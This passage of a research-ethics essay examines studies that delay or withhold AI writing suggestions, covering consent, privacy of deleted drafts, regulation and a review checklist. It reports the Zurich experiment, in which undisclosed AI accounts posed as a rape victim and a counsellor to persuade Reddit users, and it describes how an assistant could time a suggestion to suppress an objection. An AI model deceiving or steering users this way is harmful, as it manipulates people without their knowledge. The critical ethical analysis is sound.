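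The plan should also list the conditions for pausing or stopping the study. One serious incident, such as an employee missing a warning, should pause it until someone independent has investigated. A large difference between the groups in either direction could be a reason to stop, since showing the response may be the harmful option. But a researcher who checks the results five times at the usual 5% level has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't real, so the early checks need a stricter threshold.

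Some people object to choosing at random who gets help. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes the central complaint as treating equal people unequally, and reports that some people in control groups resented this. Randomizing when the assistant is paused, rather than who goes without it, largely avoids this problem because every employee gets some help and has the same chance of losing it.

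### Whether an unexplained delay is deceptive

A delay can mislead people even if the software displays nothing false. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, many participants who noticed a wait took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. A blank screen doesn't excuse a researcher who knows that users will draw this conclusion and benefits from it. Showing an animation labelled "thinking" while holding back a finished response is worse, because the label is untrue.

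Random delays are easier to defend for suggestions the user didn't request. An employee who asks for an argument expects the assistant to deliver it as soon as it can, but one who merely pauses has no particular belief about when a suggestion should appear, so a 20-second delay creates no false impression. Random delays are also likely to give better data for unrequested suggestions than for requested responses.

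The researcher can remove most of the remaining deception by telling employees in advance that "some replies may be delayed or omitted". They then know that a silence may be deliberate, but not which silences are. Like the instructions for thinking aloud, the notice shouldn't mention objections.

This general consent somewhat weakens the study's validity, because expecting delays can change how people write, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Everyone in the study sees the same notice, so the comparison between groups stays fair, but the estimate describes informed volunteers rather than all users. The researcher can test how much the notice matters by randomly giving some volunteers a vaguer version, such as "the assistant may behave differently from usual", and comparing how often volunteers who saw each version raise staff cover.

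General consent also covers only what a reasonable person would take it to mean. Someone who agrees to delayed replies hasn't agreed to let the software store their deleted sentences, or to use an assistant that secretly argues for one side.

The researcher can make up for some of what the employees lost. When an employee presses "send" on their last letter in the study, the software can save the draft for scoring, explain what it withheld, and offer a chance to revise the letter before it goes out. Explaining any earlier would affect the employee's next letter. The explanation should mention staff cover to everybody, because the employees who saw the argument need this at least as much, as the argument may have displaced their own objection. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* similarly recommends explaining a study afterwards when doing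 so beforehand would distort the results.

### Recording what people chose not to say

Deleted text is tempting to researchers because it may contain thoughts that the writer left out of the final version. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) studied such text using a random sample of about 5 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain, and analysed the 3.9 million for whom there was enough information. Over 17 days in July 2012, the software noted each time a user typed at least five characters into a post or comment box and published nothing from it within ten minutes.

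In that time, 71% of users held back at least one post or comment. They abandoned 33% of posts and 13% of comments. They abandoned status updates (34%) more often than posts on a friend's page (25%), which fits the theory that people hold back when they are unsure who will read something. Posts to groups did not fit this pattern, since people abandoned them most often (38%). The method couldn't distinguish a change of mind from an interruption such as a phone call, and it counted text as abandoned even if someone published it after more than ten minutes.

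Das and Kramer's software sent Facebook only a yes or no for whether someone had typed anything, not the words. Slate (2013) still complained that the things people explicitly choose not to share "aren't entirely private". A researcher who wants to learn whether employees thought of staff cover needs more data than Das and Kramer collected, because the software has to examine what they typed.

One compromise is to have a classifier on the employee's computer read the deleted text and send only whether it mentioned staff cover. Nobody could then check the classifier against the text, and its errors may differ between groups. To measure those errors, the researcher could ask a smaller number of volunteers to share their deleted text in full, although what volunteers delete is probably less embarrassing than what other employees delete.

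Think-aloud recordings reveal even more. An employee explaining why they want Fridays off may mention a sick parent, a second job or their opinion of the manager. Employees can't know in advance what they will say, so consent before the session isn't enough. They should also be able to listen to the recording and delete parts before anyone else hears it. They may well delete the doubts about their proposal that the study is meant to detect, so the researcher should report how much each group removed.

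Users already regard ordinary conversations with chatbots as private. Tran, Lu and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* and found that 82% considered these conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants rated them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Nearly half had nevertheless discussed health with ChatGPT.

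Each participant then judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. The scenarios randomly varied who received the data, for what purpose, and whether anyone had informed the user. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the sharing about 4 points less appropriate if no one had informed them than if someone had asked for their consent in advance. Leaving in personal details lowered the rating by another 2 points. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a university or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. University researchers should therefore not assume that people will trust them more.

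These effects are small next to the general disapproval. Even when someone had asked for consent, anonymized the conversations and removed personal details, the estimated rating was about 41, below the neutral 50. But the scenarios didn't say that the user had agreed, and people might respond more favorably to a real study's request if they could refuse it. Tran and colleagues didn't ask about deleted drafts or spoken thoughts.

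### The dispute over experiments without consent

Some researchers would not ask for consent, because asking can affect validity. In the most famous experiment of this kind, Facebook withheld some of the posts that 689,003 users would otherwise have seen from friends during a week in January 2012. For one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being withheld, depending on the user. Another group lost posts with negative words, and comparison groups lost posts at random. The withheld posts remained visible on the friends' own pages.

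Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion*, reported that when Facebook users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they used themselves fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, wrote that the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook.

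Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts over four months without revealing that they were AI. The software waited a random time, usually around 15 minutes, before posting each comment, which presumably helped the accounts seem human. After excluding posts that the posters had deleted, which were more than half of the total, the researchers found that 9% to 18% of AI comments changed the poster's mind, compared with 3% of human comments.

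In *META*, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) list some of the identities the AI assumed, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They also report that the researchers switched from the arguments their ethics commission had approved to personalized ones without consulting the commission again. The researchers replied that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

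The moderators' best argument is that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and the researchers used them for something they had not agreed to and would probably have refused. This argument holds even if nobody suffered. The moderators add that such experiments also harm communities, since members can no longer trust that they are talking to a person. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), an interview about the case, compares the moderators to a school administration, which researchers would ask before studying its pupils. The moderators also point out that OpenAI had studied persuasion less intrusively, using a downloaded copy of the forum.

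The best argument on the other side is that deploying an untested influence on everyone is also an experiment, but one from which nobody learns. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Pearson Education, which randomly assigned schools to versions of its teaching software with or without encouraging messages. Critics condemned the test, though they would probably have accepted the messages if every student had received them. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so without the test Pearson might have given everyone the worse version.

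Suppose, using the invented figures for the letter, that having the assistant for a whole session lowers the share of employees who raise staff cover from 45% to 20%. Giving it to 10,000 employees would then remove the objection from about 2,500 letters. A trial that gives it to 100 people and withholds it from another 100 would almost certainly detect the drop, and would remove the objection from about 25 letters.

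Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues found that people often objected to comparing two policies they would accept separately. In one study, participants rated a hospital director's decision about how to remind doctors of safety precautions. The average rating was 3.93 out of 5 if all doctors got the reminder on their badges and 4.35 if every room got a poster, but only 2.74 if the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of people judging a trial complained about missing consent or notice, compared with under 1% of those judging a single policy, although there was no mention of consent in either scenario.

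Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, then 30% will object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut one, but 60% will object to an experiment that might serve them either. When they reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios this way, people rated experiments no worse than the policy they liked less. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people judge both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. But 37% ranked the experiment as the best option, so the public is divided. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, contested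 a later claim that the effect does not generalize.

Even if the aversion is real and partly irrational, consent may still be necessary. Meyer and colleagues compare a trial with imposing a policy on everyone. That comparison fits a company about to launch an assistant, but not the Zurich study, because nobody was otherwise planning to introduce invented trauma counsellors across the forum. Employees can also compare notes, complain and demand a change when a policy is visible and applies to all of them. When the assistant's behaviour is secretly randomised at each pause, an employee who notices something odd can't tell whether it was deliberate.

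A trial rarely has to be secret. A word processor, for example, can show its users a one-sentence request for permission. *Subjects' and scholars' views on the ethics of political science field experiments* (2018) reports that for some designs, up to half the people surveyed would rather not be included without their express consent, which is too many for researchers to assume that users would agree. The case for testing before launch is strong, but for a study like the letter one, it supports asking people to take part rather than enrolling them without their knowledge.

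### What the rules require

The Common Rule is the main set of US rules for research on people. It binds federally funded research, and many universities apply it more widely. It defines research as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a company's internal tests usually fall outside it, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) explains. Perversely, a company can therefore attract more ethical criticism by publishing a finding than by keeping it secret. Verma notes that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

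Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the researcher couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver. A study of the letter would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the researcher could easily use the software to ask for consent. The rules also exempt some brief, harmless experiments on adults from full review, even when they involve deception, if participants agree beforehand to being unaware of or misled about the study's purpose. The notice about delayed and omitted replies could be written to get this agreement.

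The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers drafts, keystrokes and recordings that someone could link to a person. Researchers must have a legal basis for collecting them, explain the collection clearly to the person, and collect no more data than the purpose needs. Stricter conditions apply to information about health, political opinions or trade union membership, any of which could come up in a letter about working hours. Consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer. An outside researcher should therefore ask for consent, and the employer should never learn who agreed. Swissinfo reported that the local data protection commissioner in the Zurich case was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users.

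The EU's AI Act has no general rule about withholding or delaying responses. It exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Its ban on manipulative techniques would apply only if a study used them and significant harm was likely. The Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, so undisclosed AI accounts like those on Reddit would be hard to defend.

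The Act also bans systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A researcher may transcribe a think-aloud recording, but shouldn't run software on it that detects frustration in the employee's voice. Systems that monitor and evaluate workers count as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). An assistant that only suggests text isn't in this category, but it could be if the employer used the study's data to judge who thinks independently.

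### Using the measurements to steer people

A model that predicts what a user is about to think can help an assistant either keep quiet at the right moment or interrupt the thought. In an earlier invented example, the argument about recruitment lowered the share of employees who raised staff cover by 50 percentage points among those who had already mentioned the fifth day, and by 8 points among the rest. A designer who wants to protect people's thinking would withhold the argument from the first group, but one who wants to suppress the objection about staff cover would show it to them. An online shop could similarly mention free delivery just as a customer starts to doubt the price.

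Knowing people's unspoken thoughts is useful even without an assistant. If recordings show that most employees privately think staff cover is a fatal problem, their employer can use this in negotiations, even though none of them chose to say so.

The evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive is mixed, and the Zurich experiment adds little support. Comments that used the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics changed minds 18% of the time, compared with 17% for comments based on the post alone. But a prediction that someone is about to raise a particular objection is far more specific than these traits, so the result is only weak evidence that such predictions wouldn't make AI more persuasive.

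Banning any use of such predictions would also prevent the assistant from waiting when a user is close to an idea, and many people would welcome that waiting. A narrower rule would let the product use predictions to stay silent, with the user's knowledge, but never to choose what to suggest or when to interrupt. An outside auditor could check this by comparing how often the assistant speaks when the model predicts an objection and when it doesn't. If the assistant speaks more often just before likely objections, the company should have to explain why. When the predictions are used only for research, the safest policy is to delete individual predictions once the researcher has calculated the group results.

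### A review checklist for the four-day-week study

A reviewer can ask these questions about any study of this kind. The answers describe a version of the letter study that should pass review.

| Question | Answer for the letter study |
|---|---|
| Does the study need to be this intrusive? | Final letters are enough to estimate the average effect. Only a small group of volunteers thinks aloud. |
| Which moments can it affect? | Pauses in proposals about working hours. Drafts that mention illness, harassment or dismissal are excluded. |
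| What could an employee lose? | Up to three suggestions per letter. A button brings up any withheld suggestion, and warnings always appear. |
| What do employees know beforehand? | A study is under way, some suggestions may come late or not at all, and the software will analyse their letters. |
| Does the screen display anything false? | No. It never shows "thinking" when a response is ready. |
| Can employees refuse? | Yes. A university asks them, and the employer doesn't learn who agreed. |
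| What happens to deleted text? | With separate consent, a classifier on the employee's computer reports only whether it mentioned staff cover. |
| Who can hear recordings? | Employees remove what they like first. Only the coders hear the rest. |
| What does the employer receive? | Average results for groups of at least 20 people, with no letters, recordings or individual predictions. |
| What stops the study? | One serious incident, or a difference between groups that passes a threshold set in advance. |
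| What do employees learn afterwards? | Which suggestions the software withheld, and that staff cover may be worth addressing, before the letter goes out. |
| Could anyone reuse the data to steer employees? | The contract forbids it, and the researcher deletes individual predictions after the analysis. |
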